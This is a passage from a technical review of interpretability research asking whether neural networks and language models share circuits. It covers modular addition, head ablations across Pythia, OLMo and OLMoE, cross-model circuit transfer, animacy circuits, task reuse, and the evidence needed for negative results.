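McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, accept that the two circuits compute their features differently, but argue that both carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each neuron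 fires for a band of possible answers along a circle, and the bands from circles with different spacings overlap at the correct answer.

This description is general, but it can be tested. It predicts that the number of different spacings should grow only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this in both kinds of network. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) also argue from hundreds of circuits that the two architectures' representations are geometrically equivalent. Whether the networks share an algorithm therefore depends partly on how much detail the description of the algorithm includes.

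### One task in three language models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three language models that use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, ablated each group, and compared the effect with that of ablating random heads from the same layers. On the names task, accuracy changed by these numbers of percentage points:

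| Heads ablated | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group mattered most in each model. In Pythia, heads attended to the right name, as name movers do, but were apparently unnecessary. Xu ran the same kind of test on three other tasks and concluded that researchers can reuse the method on a new model but have to find the circuit again.

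A head's attention pattern is not enough to show that a task depends on that head. In one task, Pythia reads where two people live and then has to name one person's city. Ablating the five heads that best fitted the expected pattern raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the text and apparently interfere with the task.

The evidence that the models use different circuits for the names task is weaker. Accuracy here is how often the model's top prediction is the right name, and OLMoE's top prediction is often a word that isn't a name. Ablating OLMoE's S-inhibition heads barely changed accuracy but cut the logit difference between the names from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore matter in all three models on at least one measure.

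Backup heads, like those in GPT-2 small, could also explain the result for Pythia's name movers. When Xu ablated Pythia's name movers and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition heads alone, and the model began to give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Tigges and colleagues had also found working name movers in smaller and larger Pythia models.

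Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for many tasks, because ablating these heads did the most damage to OLMoE on three of the four tasks. The evidence is thin for one of the three, Greater-Than. Ablating the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the task's own heads, but ablating the task's own heads lowered the logit difference slightly more.

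### Predicting one model's circuit from another's

If components in two models correspond, a circuit from a small model should help to locate the circuit in a larger one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested this by learning a translation between the models. Let $s_S$ list the importance of every head and MLP block in the small model for some task. A matrix $W$ turns this list into a mask for the large model's components:

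$$m=\sigma(s_S W)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each entry to between 0 and 1. Each component in the large model then gets a mixture of its activations on the original and counterfactual prompts, with $m_j$ as the share from the original. Training adjusts $W$ so that the large model's predictions stay close to normal while the average mask stays small.

In the hardest test, the researchers trained the matrix $W$ on five tasks and used it to predict the circuit for a sixth. When they used Llama 3's 1-billion-parameter model to predict circuits in its 3-billion-parameter model, the predicted circuits had an average performance ratio of 0.44, compared with 0.25 for a random matrix. When they shuffled the small model's importance scores, the average fell to about 0.30. The predictions therefore depended on which components mattered in the small model, not only on which parts of the large model are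 generally useful.

Searching the large model directly gave an average of only 0.38, but this was a weak standard to beat, because on three of the six tasks the direct search did little or no better than a random matrix. The results for multiple-choice questions show how transfer varies between pairs of models. The last column is the share of the direct search's advantage over a random matrix that the predicted circuit achieved:

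| Models | Random | Predicted | Direct | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report higher percentages because they divide the predicted score by the direct one without subtracting the random score. By their measure, the first Qwen pair recovers 28%, but a random matrix would recover 23%. Even the table's figures are optimistic because they use the best result from up to three ways of training $W$. Transfer clearly worked for one pair of related models and barely at all for two others.

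### Animacy in four models

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a circuit behind a less clear-cut ability. In one pair of prompts, a model should predict a person after "The victim was examined by the" and a thing or event after "The victim was blinded by the". They measured the average logit of over 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of over 400 other nouns. GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B got both prompts right in 45–50% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The team studied only those pairs.

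In every model, EAP-IG found a circuit that was at least 85% faithful. Qwen's circuit needed only 1.7% of the edges, and the others needed 7–13%. Random circuits of the same size did far worse, and ablating the 20 most important edges almost eliminated the behaviour. The circuits also had a similar outline. Information about the verb passed through the first MLP block, attention heads moved it along, and later MLP blocks turned it into a preference for one kind of noun. But this outline is general enough that it could describe circuits for many other tasks.

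The team then tested each circuit, within its own model, on new sentences, on names in place of common nouns, and on both changes together. The table gives the accuracy of the circuit, with the full model's in brackets:

| Model | New sentences | Names | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
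| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

The circuits usually performed well under one change but not under both, although the full models still did well. Punzo and colleagues therefore describe each one as a circuit for animacy-sensitive behaviour, not *the* circuit for animacy. Finding such a circuit in all four models shows that the method works on all four, but not that the models share a mechanism.

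### Reuse between tasks

Within one model, researchers can directly compare the components used for different tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* found that the circuits for the names task and the coloured-objects task share around 78% of their heads and work in largely the same way. The tasks share little wording, but both require the model to choose among earlier words and copy one.

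*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) compares heads chosen using different types of semantic relation. Heads chosen using a mixture of all types had a larger average effect on a target relation (1.46) than heads chosen using only that relation (1.40) or its wider family (1.31). This suggests a common core with some specialisation. But the mixed set of heads, like the mixed circuit for addition and boxes, could combine separate mechanisms.

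It therefore helps to test transfer in both directions, as Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) did in *Induction Meets Biology*. They studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, which are trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, either exactly or with some amino acids changed by mutation. The models could fill a gap in one copy using the other, with about 99% accuracy for exact repeats and 79% for approximate ones.

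In ESM-3, the circuit for exact repeats needed about 14% of the components and the one for approximate repeats about 17%. When circuits differ in size, a single overlap figure can hide that one contains most of the other. If two circuits have 14 and 17 components and share 13, their overlap is 13 of 18 distinct components, or 72%, but the shared components make up 93% of the smaller circuit and 76% of the larger.

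Pomerants and colleagues found this kind of containment, and the transfer tests supported it. The circuit for approximate repeats worked fully on exact ones, but the circuits for exact repeats did not work fully on approximate ones. The model apparently uses a common mechanism for both and adds something to handle mutations.

The common mechanism includes induction heads, which attend from the gap to the matching position in the other copy. Other parts are specific to biology, such as neurons that respond to groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution. The two models work similarly, but only ESM-3 uses neurons related to the protein's local folding, perhaps because its training data included protein structures.

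### When is a negative result convincing?

Low edge overlap is not enough to show that two circuits use different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found average overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66 even between variants of one task in one model.

When researchers compare circuits between models, the baseline should be the same model retrained from a different seed, as it is for features. Xu had only one copy of each model, so apparent effects of architecture or data could be due to the seed. In Xu's earlier work on a much smaller model, the particular induction heads changed from seed to seed, but nobody knows whether the most important *kind* of head would also change.

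The models should also be able to do the task on the prompts used. Xu reports that GPT-2 small preferred the right name only 57% of the time, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%, so Xu's prompts or scoring probably differed from theirs. Before concluding that a role is absent, researchers should ablate likely backups together and check the logit difference as well as accuracy.

To conclude that there is no difference, researchers need to know how small a difference their test could detect. Makou and colleagues tried their methods on models with two known mechanisms, and also calculated the smallest difference that their transfer test on word frequency could reliably detect. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, in circuits' accuracy on their own frequency band over other bands. It could easily have missed a smaller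 advantage.
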